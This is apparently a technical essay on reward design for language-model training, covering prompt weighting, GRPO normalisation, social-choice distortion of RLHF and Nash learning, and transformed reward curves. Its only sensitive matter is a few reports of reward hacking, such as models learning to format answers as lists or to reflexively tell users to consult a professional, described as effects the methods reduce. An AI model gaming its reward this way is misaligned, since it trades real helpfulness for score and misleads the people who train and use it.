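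The remaining method treats a grade as a probability, for example 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%. These grades correspond to reward gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the largest gap is less than five times the smallest. No choice of grade could express the 500 to 1 ratio in the medical example.

Designers choose all these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data instead, with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model predicts a gap s between two responses, and learned thresholds ζ divide the line of possible gaps into grades. When a response is better by grade k, the model assumes

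$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

The top grade has an infinite upper threshold. About 85% of the predicted grades on held-out pairs were within one level of the labeller's.

The method uses only the order of the grades, so renumbering them 1, 2, 3 and 100 would change nothing. The distances between thresholds come from the assumed logistic noise in people's grading, as reward gaps do in the Bradley–Terry model. If the model can place every training pair in its correct grade, the noise no longer limits the scale, and scaling up all gaps and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large values. The top grade also has no upper limit, so a fatal error and a merely serious one can get the same label.

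The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so grades are comparable between prompts if labellers use them that way, which depends largely on the instructions. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. That makes the grades clearer and gives reward models a more precise training signal, but it defines the grades by agreement. A corrected spelling mistake would get the top grade because nearly everyone would prefer it. For the grades to reflect stakes, the instructions would have to define them by consequences, for instance by having labellers consider what would happen if the user acted on the worse response.

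### Prompt weights and severity costs

A designer who distrusts reward magnitudes within a prompt can still weight prompts by their stakes, for example by multiplying GOPO's rank-based advantages by a weight w(x) for each prompt x. The judgement about stakes is then entirely in w, where the designer can inspect and debate it.

A prompt's weight applies to every difference between its responses, however small. Suppose all the sampled answers to a question about a drug give the safe dose and differ only in tone. A weight of 500 then makes tone on this prompt count 500 times as much as anything on an ordinary prompt. A better weight would depend on the sampled group, for example on the difference in harm between its best and worst responses, although the responses in between would still be equally spaced.

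Assigning a penalty to each outcome avoids this problem. For example, *RadHiera* (2025) describes a reward for training a model to write radiology reports that gives larger weights to critical conditions such as a collapsed lung. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, tested the effect of such weights in isolation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose which questions to ask a patient. A scoring rule valued each question by how much the answer should lower the expected penalty for a wrong diagnosis, and the model learned to ask the question with the highest value. In one version the penalty was 1 for every wrong diagnosis, and in the other it rose from 1 to 3 with the severity of the disease.

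With severity costs, the number of wrong or missing diagnoses among 667 patients with severe conditions fell from 46 to 29. Overall accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.1%, and the model asked slightly fewer questions. The patients were synthetic, the test covered nine conditions, and the comparison used one training run per version. The design is still instructive because the final stage of training was ordinal. Severity affected the average over possible diseases and answers, and the language model then learned only which question ranked first.

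The weights are hard to choose. The fairness benchmark in *HALF* (2025) weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1, while the medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) weights severe, moderate and mild harms 24:8:1. The medical weights came from a search for values that kept rankings stable, so they don't measure how bad the harms are. An update that removes ten mild harms and adds one severe harm is an improvement at 3 to 1 but makes the model much worse at 24 to 1. Developers can at least check whether such a change in weights would alter their choice between two models.

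Assigning responses to severity levels is easier than deciding how much numerical weight each level should get. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI has a reasoning model grade responses on a four-level scale that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. OpenAI used these grades to evaluate models, but a similar grader could supply labels for training.

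The methods differ in what they add to a plain ordering:

| Added information | Gaps within a prompt | Stakes between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for the better response | Yes | Yes, if labellers' scales are comparable |
| Grades used as margins or probabilities, or in ordinal regression | Coarsely | Only if grades reflect consequences, and only up to the top grade |
| Loss multiplied by the grade | Only where labels conflict | As a priority when the network can't fit every pair |
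| Ranks multiplied by a prompt weight | No | Yes |
| Costs for severity levels | Between levels, not within them | Yes |

### How GRPO removes the stakes again

A reward that accurately represents stakes doesn't help if the training method discards them. Suppose a safe dose scores 100 more than a dangerous one, and a polished sentence scores 0.2 more than a clumsy one. If half the responses in each group are good, GRPO gives the good ones an advantage of 1 and the bad ones −1 on both prompts, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The polished sentence therefore gets the same weight in training as the safe dose. Without that division, the advantages are ±50 for the dose and ±0.1 for the sentence, which preserves the reward's 500-to-1 ratio.

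Whitfill and Slocum's companion result explains why this invariance is harmful. Adding a separate constant to each prompt's rewards, or multiplying all rewards by one common positive factor, never changes which model the developer prefers, so an objective can safely ignore both changes. GRPO also ignores multiplication by a different positive factor for each prompt, even though those factors represent the prompts' relative stakes.

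*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Its rewards measure how well a response meets a prompt's requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the division would inflate small differences between nearly tied responses. In a diagnostic run with a 7B model, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. However, that version also multiplied the advantages by 6, which makes its steps larger than GRPO's whenever a group's standard deviation exceeds one sixth, so some of the gain may come from step size.

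When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes a prompt's weight depend on its difficulty instead of its stakes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the update from a prompt is a direction, from wrong answers towards right ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation in GRPO and by its square in Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the multiplier is 66% of its value for an even split under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Across 215,608 mathematics problems, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

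*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still weights questions by difficulty, through the factor p(1−p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. That factor reflects how easily a small change to the model moves p, and it is largest at 50%. In Dr. GRPO's objective itself, a one-point rise in p counts the same whether the question is about a drug dose or a crossword clue. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards therefore lets differences in stakes affect training only if the rewards reflect them.

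Experiments on mathematics offer little evidence on how to weigh prompts, because every question has the same stakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by each prompt's standard deviation, and found that it kept wrong answers from growing ever longer. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length, which is the more likely cause. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing, using an 8B model. All three performed similarly. This is reassuring for a designer who wants to drop the per-prompt division, since doing so doesn't seem to hurt performance on the tasks where GRPO is most popular.

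Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a good default. It controls the step size and, as *SeeUPO* (2026) points out, applies the same constants to every sample, so the best policy stays the same. If a designer prefers to keep GRPO's per-prompt division, the prompt weight has to multiply the advantage, because the division would cancel a weight applied to the reward.

Large weights make training noisier. If one prompt in a batch of 100 has a weight of 500 and the others have a weight of 1, it has 83% of the total weight. Assuming each prompt's update is equally noisy before weighting, the batch is about as noisy as an unweighted batch of one or two prompts. The designer can avoid most of this noise by drawing high-stakes prompts more often instead of giving them larger weights. Drawing them 500 times as often produces the same average update, up to a constant, and also works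 with GRPO's division. This requires many different high-stakes prompts, because a model that sees the same few questions thousands of times may memorise the answers.

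## Weighing people who care to different degrees

Sampling a prompt more often makes it count for more, but this doesn't help when people disagree about the best answer to that prompt and some care much more than others.

Suppose many people ask for the same biscuit recipe. Response A is short. Response B adds a paragraph about allergens, which mildly annoys 70% of these people and matters a lot to the 30% who are baking for someone with an allergy.

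| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy | 70% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Allergy | 30% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.83 |

If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 70% of comparisons, although B has the higher average utility. If the intensities are swapped, so that the 70% value B at only 0.1 and the 30% value A at 0.8, the averages become 0.87 for A and 0.34 for B. Everyone's ordering is the same in both cases, so a method that receives only orderings must choose the same response for both populations and gets one of them wrong, just as it fails one of Whitfill and Slocum's two developers.

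Switching between GRPO and GOPO can't fix this, because both start from a reward that already combines everyone's labels into one number per response.

### What it takes to compare people

Kenneth Arrow studied rules that use only individual orderings to rank three or more options for a group. He showed in 1951 that if such a rule works for any set of orderings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options using only people's orderings of that pair, it must follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants.

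Amartya Sen later widened Arrow's framework to allow richer information. The transformations of people's utilities that leave the information intact define each kind:

| Information | Transformations that preserve it | What one can ask | Example of a rule it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderings only | A separate increasing function for each person | Which response does this person prefer? | Majority vote |
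| Separate cardinal utilities | A separate positive factor and constant for each person | Is one step larger than another for the same person? | Highest total after rescaling everyone to the same range |
| Comparable differences | One shared positive factor, separate constants | Does one person gain more than another loses? | Highest total utility |
| Comparable levels | One shared increasing function | Who is worse off? | Best outcome for the worst-off person |

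Comparing average utilities, as in the recipe example, requires differences in utility to be comparable between people. If we could multiply the utilities of the people without allergies by 10 and leave the others unchanged, A would have the higher total. Rescaling everyone's utilities to range from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because with only two responses each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, which is a majority vote again.

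Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes comparisons between people as a long-standing way to escape Arrow's theorem, but argues that they help less than one might hope. Even when utility differences and levels can be compared across people, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, a designer who dislikes inequality might maximise the product of people's utilities, which favours utilities of 4 and 4 over 1 and 9, by 16 to 9. This rule also needs a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to every utility preserves all differences and levels but changes the products to 196 and 209, which reverses the choice.

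### The ordinalist objection

Lionel Robbins and other ordinalists denied that anyone could compare the strength of different people's preferences by observation. Doubling one person's utilities doesn't change any of their choices, even between gambles, so nobody can tell from choices alone that one person's loss is twice another's. On this view, adding up utilities across people reflects the designer's values rather than anything measured.

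Utilitarians can accept much of this and still reply that a developer who trains one policy for everyone has to weigh people's interests against each other somehow. Counting votes also does this, and it lets one person's mild annoyance cancel another's allergic reaction. People do compare how much things matter to different people, for instance when they judge that it would be worse to be the guest with the allergy than the reader with an extra paragraph.

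The comparisons needn't be exact. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only full comparability and none, and set out to treat the cases in between. Averaged across the whole population, choosing B in the recipe example lowers the majority's utility by 0.07 and raises the minority's by 0.24. So B is better unless a unit of utility for the majority counts more than 3.4 times as much as a unit for the minority. A designer who is confident that the ratio is below 3.4 can choose B without knowing its exact value.

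### How much average utility a method can lose

Social choice theorists measure the cost of missing intensities by distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to fine-tuning. If U(π) is the average utility that people get from policy π, and π̂ is the policy that a method learns from unlimited comparisons, then

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)}$$

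where the maximum covers every policy that the KL constraint allows. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst population, people get half the average utility they could have had.

A voting rule that uses only people's rankings can't avoid large distortion, even when those rankings contain no noise. Suppose 51% of people value one response at 0.01 and another at 0, while 49% value the first at 0 and the second at 1. A majority vote picks the first and yields about a hundredth of the available utility. Even if everyone's utilities are rescaled to a common range, the distortion of any voting rule, including a randomised one, grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of responses, as Gölz and colleagues recount.

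Noisy choices reveal some information about how strongly people care. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). In this section, β is the sharpness of people's choices and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With β = 5, people without allergies choose recipe A only 62% of the time, because they hardly care, while people with allergies choose B 98% of the time. A's overall share drops from 70% to 44%, so B wins. With β = 20, people without allergies choose A more consistently, and A wins again with 62%.

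Win rates only partly reflect how strongly people care, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. If the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with the gap, win rates would reveal differences in average utility exactly. On the logistic curve, a gap of 1 moves the choice probability by less than ten gaps of 0.1 do in total, so one person has less influence than ten people who each care a tenth as much.

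Gölz and colleagues use this to build a population that defeats every method. Take β = 5 and many possible responses. About 20% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. These shares balance so that every comparison is a coin flip. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but no method can find it, since the data would look the same whichever response was special. Shrinking the majority's utilities towards zero, and adjusting the shares to match, pushes the ratio up to

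$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

| Sharpness β | People choose the best possible response over the worst | D(β) | Share of achievable utility guaranteed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

No method can guarantee less distortion than D(β) if each person gives one comparison and there are enough possible responses. If people give two or more comparisons, a method might do better by using the pattern within each person's answers. With m possible responses, the bound then covers only methods that assign probability at most 1/m to a response that loses to every other response.

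### What a reward model does with disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's comparisons and then maximises that reward. This amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a random response from the pool that supplied the comparisons.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. With unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each response, the best-fitting reward r satisfies

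$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pool}}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

because at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate against the pool must equal its actual one. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the reward ranks responses by Borda score. The rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. A network that can't set each reward freely may do worse, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a linear reward model ranks two responses in the opposite order to everyone in the population.

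With no KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most D(β)², which is 6.4 at β = 5, and at least about β when β is large.

### Learning without a reward

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

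$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Each step moves the policy towards responses that people prefer to an opponent's, and a KL penalty keeps both the policy and the opponent close to the reference policy. In practice, the opponent usually comes from earlier versions of the policy.

Without the KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, it gets all the probability. If the win rates form a cycle, the policy mixes the responses.

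Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly D(β), the lowest that any method can guarantee, and it does so under any KL constraint. The proof is short. Both players choose from the same policies, so the solution π_N at least ties with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, π*. Gölz and colleagues also bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which gives, for any two policies,

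$$\Pr(\pi\succ\pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi) - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi')$$

Here β/4 is the curve's slope at zero, where it is steepest, and σ(β) − ½ is its average slope over utility gaps from 0 to 1. Substituting π_N and π* makes the left side at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π_N) is at most the ratio of the two slopes, D(β).

### Why the method without a scale does better

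Under a KL constraint, the method that builds a numerical scale can do exponentially worse at maximizing average utility, even though average utility is a cardinal criterion. The following example adapts Gölz and colleagues' proof, with β = 5 and three possible answers to a programming question.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
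| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

Suppose the comparisons come from an older model that gives the thorough answer 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the plain and niche answers. The reference policy gives the plain and niche answers about half the time each and almost never gives the thorough one. The KL constraint lets training shift probability between the plain and niche answers, but not make the thorough answer common.

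People prefer the plain answer to the niche one 71% of the time. But nearly all the comparisons involve the thorough answer. The niche answer beats the thorough one 3.6% of the time, and the plain answer does so 3.2% of the time. A reward that fits those two win rates predicts that people choose plain over niche only 47% of the time. The few direct comparisons between plain and niche can't outweigh the rest, so the niche answer gets the higher reward and RLHF shifts almost all the probability to it. Nash learning uses the 71% directly and shifts to the plain answer, which has 6.5 times the average utility of the niche one. That ratio rises to about 500 with β = 10, a plain answer worth 0.1, a minority of one person in 5,000 and an even more lopsided pool of comparisons.

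DPO has the same weakness, because in this setting it learns the same policy as RLHF. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit.

So the damage comes from reducing a table of win rates to one number per response. Nash learning needs no reward scale, but like IPO it still depends on magnitudes, because they affect the win rates. It becomes invariant to monotone transformations of people's utilities only when choices are noiseless, in which case D(β) is infinite.

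*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF's exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison pool and the reference policy. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, distortion in a representative regime grows roughly as β times B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the pool and under the policy. When the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to β, as it is for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger. A developer who wants to keep a reward model should therefore collect comparisons between the reference policy's own responses instead of reusing an older model's.

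### What the guarantee assumes

These results don't answer Robbins, because they assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one person can matter, and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The second assumption lets the method infer how strongly people care from the noise in their choices, but it can easily fail. If people with allergies label carelessly, with β = 1 while everyone else has β = 5, recipe A wins 53% of comparisons, and the method can't tell their carelessness from indifference.

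Distortion also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. In the coin-flip population, adding 1 to everyone's utilities would leave all choices and utility differences unchanged but lower the ratio from about 2.5 to 1.1. Distortion describes the worst-case population, which may not resemble a developer's users. The analysis considers one prompt at a time, so how to weight prompts by their stakes remains a separate decision.

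Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, provide some evidence on typical losses. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, gave each method one simulated, noiseless comparison per person, and measured distortion on held-out ratings. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off of six overlapping groups, which is mild given that there is no theoretical guarantee in this setting. The untrained reference policy, which served all four coffees equally often, did better, with a distortion of 1.12 for its own worst-off group. Compared with that policy, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

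Brodkey and colleagues' own method lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. In theory, it achieves D(β) for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and its distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the KL constraint allows. In the recipe example, a policy that depended on whether a user has an allergy could give each person the version they prefer, so nobody would have to weigh annoyance against illness.

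When everyone must get the same response, a designer can address this by learning more from each person. One way is to ask people how much they would pay, though this has the problems with wealth already described. Halpern and colleagues report that response times can also indicate how strongly people care, and that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under mild structural conditions. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50% win rate. Repeat labels from the same people can distinguish the two, provided people don't just repeat the answer they remember. The designer may already have collected these labels to test the Bradley–Terry scale.

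## Choosing a curve for the reward

A designer who has set weights for prompts and people still has to decide which numbers training should average. Ranking policies by win rate doesn't avoid this choice, because the reference policy then determines the scale on which responses are scored.

### How the reference policy sets the scale

If the calibrated reward is the utility function and ties are rare, the difference in utility between two responses is the probability that a response sampled from the reference policy scores between them. Trivial differences between responses can therefore produce large differences in utility. If half of the reference policy's recipes differ only in how they format the ingredients, and the reward model gives some formats slightly higher scores, moving from the lowest-scoring recipe in that half to the highest adds 0.5 to the calibrated reward.

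Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, proved that a random benchmark supplies a utility function for gambles in the same way. Let V be a random benchmark, independent of the gamble X, and let U(x) be the chance that V is at most x. Then

$$\Pr(X \ge V) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(X)\big]$$

The chance of doing at least as well as the benchmark is an expected utility, with the benchmark's distribution function as the utility function. Conversely, any continuous, increasing utility function over a bounded range of prizes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the distribution function of some benchmark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi conclude that utility is a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment. Each comparison with the benchmark uses only the order of the prizes, but differences in the chance of meeting the benchmark are meaningful.

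Applying the same increasing function to the gamble and the benchmark doesn't change the chance that the gamble beats the benchmark, but changing only the benchmark does. A benchmark that is usually low makes the utility function concave, which produces risk aversion. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, add that a benchmark clustered around the status quo makes the curve S-shaped, so people seek risk below the status quo and avoid it above. Likewise, if the reference policy's rewards cluster around a typical value, win-rate training will make the policy seek risk in the raw reward below that value and avoid it above.

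In the medicine example, A always gives the ok response, while B gives the good one 60% of the time and the bad one otherwise. A ranked above B with the weak reference policy in the first row below. A strong reference policy reverses this result, even though everyone still orders the responses the same way.

| Reference policy's share of bad, ok and good responses | Their calibrated rewards | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
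|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.30, 0.75, 0.95 | 75% | 69% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 25% | 44% |

With the weak reference policy, the step from bad to ok is 2.25 times the step from ok to good. With the strong one, the ratio is reversed.

This affects developers who train in rounds and use each round's model as the next reference policy. As the model improves, bad answers become rare, and the gap in calibrated reward between a bad answer and an acceptable one shrinks. Matrenok and colleagues show that, with a fixed reward, N rounds of training with penalty β reach the same optimum as a single round with penalty β/N. This no longer holds if the developer recalculates the calibrated reward against each new reference policy. GOPO in effect recalculates it at every step, because it ranks responses within a group from the current policy. A response that beats a share q of the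 current policy's responses has an average advantage of 4q − 2.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi's result requires the benchmark to be independent of the gamble. Sampling the two responses separately ensures this for a single prompt, but not across prompts, because both policies do better on easy prompts. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss a similar problem with investments, where the same nominal return is worth less when inflation is high. They set a separate target for each level of inflation and average the chances of meeting them. The calibrated reward does the same by giving each prompt its own benchmark.

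### A curve for responses that are good enough

Wang and colleagues derived a curve for the raw Bradley–Terry reward from an explicit aim, which was to sample from the reference policy's responses on the condition that they are "good". By Bayes' rule, this policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x,\text{good}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\Pr(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the trained policy is proportional to π_ref multiplied by the probability that the response is good, raised to the power 1/β. The designer can then use β to control how strongly training favours good responses. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the optimal policy for a utility u is proportional to π_ref·exp(u/β). The two policies are the same if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

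It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, with reward r_ref(x). The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting r_ref(x) also removes the arbitrary constant C(x) that comparisons leave undetermined.

If people prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the two responses' raw rewards differ by 2.3. With β = 1, training on the raw reward therefore multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.09. If the reference response is already good, few people would notice the difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues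 doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect it.

The slope of the curve, the utility gained per unit of reward, equals the chance that people would prefer the reference response to the one being scored. It is 0.98 for a response 4 units below the reference value, 0.5 at the reference value, and 0.02 at 4 units above it. Training therefore concentrates on responses that aren't yet good enough.

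The designer still has to choose the reference value. If it is too high, nearly all responses lie on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has little effect. If it is too low, the curve flattens while there is still much to improve. Wang and colleagues found that the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt was a good default. For harmlessness, they used the reward of a stock refusal instead.

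They tested the curve on a small PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. Two larger models, neither of which supplied the training reward, judged the results. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward on both tasks, with both judges and at every distance from the reference policy. At similar distances, it produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. It also reduced two shortcuts that the raw reward had encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

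Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference value without applying the curve made no difference, as expected, because it doesn't change the KL-penalised optimum. Applying the curve with a reference value of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

*Preference As Reward*, a method from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), uses a related curve without the logarithm. It averages σ(r − r_ref), the chance that people prefer the response to a reference response, over several references, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest at the reference value and, unlike the log-sigmoid, flattens at low scores as well as high ones, so improving a terrible response adds almost as little reward as improving an excellent one.

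### Adding up several rewards

Developers often train separate reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add the scores. With raw rewards, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that people prefer to the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one they prefer 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. The raw rewards have the same sum, so training treats the two responses alike.

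The transformed rewards are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements on the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both. This probability is 81% for the balanced response and 45% for the other, so with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by 1.8.

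The independence assumption can fail, because someone who spots a wrong dose will call the answer both unhelpful and harmful. If each judgement is favourable 80% of the time and the two always agree, the answer is good on both properties 80% of the time, but the sum implies 64%.

Transforming several rewards before adding them can change which response best-of-n selects, although transforming a single reward can't. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score, counting it as a success if it beat the reference policy's median on both properties. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards they found. It also did better in KL-penalised training, including when the policy stayed close to the reference policy. Reward hacking is limited when the policy stays that close, so they attribute most of the gain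 there to requiring both properties.

The reference values take the place of weights. Lowering the one for harmlessness makes that reward flatten sooner, which shifts training towards helpfulness.

### Curves for how people will use the responses

A model that gives an excellent response 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise is frustrating for someone who draws only one response. But a program that draws four responses and keeps the best will get an excellent one 76% of the time. An attacker who needs only one bad response in four tries will succeed more than 99% of the time.

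Balashankar and colleagues therefore optimise the win rate after such a procedure, comparing, for instance, the best of four responses from the trained policy with the best of four from the reference policy. They prove that ordinary KL-penalised training can always achieve the optimum with a suitably transformed reward. For best-of-n and worst-of-n, if there are no ties, the win rate and KL divergence that a curve produces don't depend on the reward model or the reference policy, so a designer can compare curves by calculation, without training anything.

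The table below shows the results of applying their formulas to four curves of the calibrated reward C. Each policy has a KL divergence of 0.19 from the reference policy, the same as best-of-2. The second and third columns show how often each policy's responses fall in the worst and best tenths of the reference policy's responses.

| Curve | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Plain win rate | Best-of-4 win rate | Worst-of-4 win rate |
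|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 3% | 23% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| log C | 1% | 19% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| e^(10C) | 7% | 30% | 63% | 77% | 60% |
| −e^(−10C) | 0.1% | 14% | 63% | 59% | 82% |

The identity curve (which leaves C unchanged) and the logarithm are both optimal or nearly optimal for the plain win rate. The logarithm also follows from Wang and colleagues' derivation if "good" means beating a random response from the reference policy and comparisons are noiseless, because the chance of being good is then C. The resulting policy is exactly best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1.

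The exponentials give up some plain win rate for a better result at one end. With e^(10C), the best tenth of the reference policy's responses takes up 63% of the curve's range, and with −e^(−10C) the worst tenth does. Balashankar and colleagues computed optimised curves numerically and found that e^(10C) does almost as well for best-of-4, as does −e^(−10C) for worst-of-4. For best-of-2 and worst-of-2, exponents of 5C and −5C work better.

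They then trained PaLM 2 models, estimating C from 100 reference responses per prompt, and used a larger PaLM 2 model as judge. Compared with the best competing method, the positive exponential raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, and the negative exponential raised the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. The identity curve beat its competitors on plain win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness, and roughly matched them on summaries. The judge agreed with human labels only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

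When answers are simply right or wrong, the reward has only two values, and choosing a curve amounts to choosing a scale for each prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* derives the scale that maximises the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, minus the KL penalty. A correct answer should earn

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

where p* is the optimal policy's chance of answering correctly in one attempt. With k = 4 and β = 1, a correct answer earns 1.36 on a question that the reference policy gets right 10% of the time, and 0.004 on one that it gets right 90% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the hard question to 30% and leaves the easy one at 90%. Ordinary training with k = 1 would raise them to 23% and 96%.

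In experiments on competition mathematics, models trained with k = 1 gained most when they had few attempts, and their lead over the untrained model shrank as attempts increased. Training with a larger k usually reduced accuracy on the first attempt but improved results with many attempts. Code generation, where the reward was the share of tests passed, showed the same pattern. These scales weight prompts by difficulty, so the stakes of a prompt still need a separate weight.

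### Computing the normalising constant

The quantile reward of Matrenok and colleagues avoids having to estimate the normalising constant Z, because the reference policy's quantiles are uniformly distributed on every prompt. This still works if the designer applies a curve f to the quantile t. The constant is then a one-dimensional integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt$$

The integral ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt must be finite, which is true for any curve f with an upper limit. For f(t) = log t, the integral is β/(β + 1). A designer who wants normally distributed rewards can use the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which gives exp(1/(2β²)).

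Their method, QRPO, then adjusts the policy by squared error until

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = f(t) - \beta\log Z$$

A response becomes more likely only if the right-hand side is positive. With f(t) = t and β = 0.1, this requires a quantile above 0.77, so QRPO's training target makes only the best 23% of reference responses more likely. With β = 0.01, the figure falls to 5%.

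Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO (a relative of DPO that adjusts for response length) and REBEL (which fits differences in reward). They trained 225 models with each method. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the best Llama model trained with QRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% with one dataset and 49.8% with another. SimPO's rates were 49.2% and 47.0%, and DPO's were 47.7% and 39.4%. With a Mistral model, QRPO was slightly ahead on one dataset and level with DPO and SimPO on the other. On programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

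QRPO also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO did, but so did REBEL. Since REBEL uses raw reward differences, QRPO's use of ranks is probably not the cause. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the reward model's correction for length gets lost when a developer reduces its scores to "better" and "worse".

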